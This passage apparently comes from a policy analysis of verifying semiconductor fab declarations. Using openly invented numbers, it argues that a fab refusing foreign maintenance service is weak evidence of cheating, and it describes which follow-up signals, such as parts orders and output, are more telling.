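A sudden refusal of foreign service is worth investigating, but it is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. Suppose 100 declared fabs use foreign service, and two of them are hiding something. In a given year, half of the cheating fabs refuse service, and so do 4 percent of the honest ones, perhaps to save money. The verifier can expect about five refusals, one of them from a cheating fab. Now suppose Chinese service firms improve and 30 percent of honest fabs switch to them. There would be about 30 refusals, still only one of them from a cheating fab. These figures are invented, but a refusal would become weaker evidence as local service improved.

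The fab's next actions are more informative. If it stops foreign visits but keeps ordering parts, it has probably moved its maintenance in-house, and can easily prove this by showing inspectors the scanners. If it also stops ordering parts and its output falls, it may be closing lines, or the state may have decided that keeping outsiders away is worth the lost output. A refusal needs the most explanation when it comes just before the first reports are due, from a fab that has depended on foreign service for years.

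If output holds up without foreign engineers or foreign parts, the verifier can conclude that someone in the country can now keep those tools running. An undeclared fab could then probably run without foreign help too.
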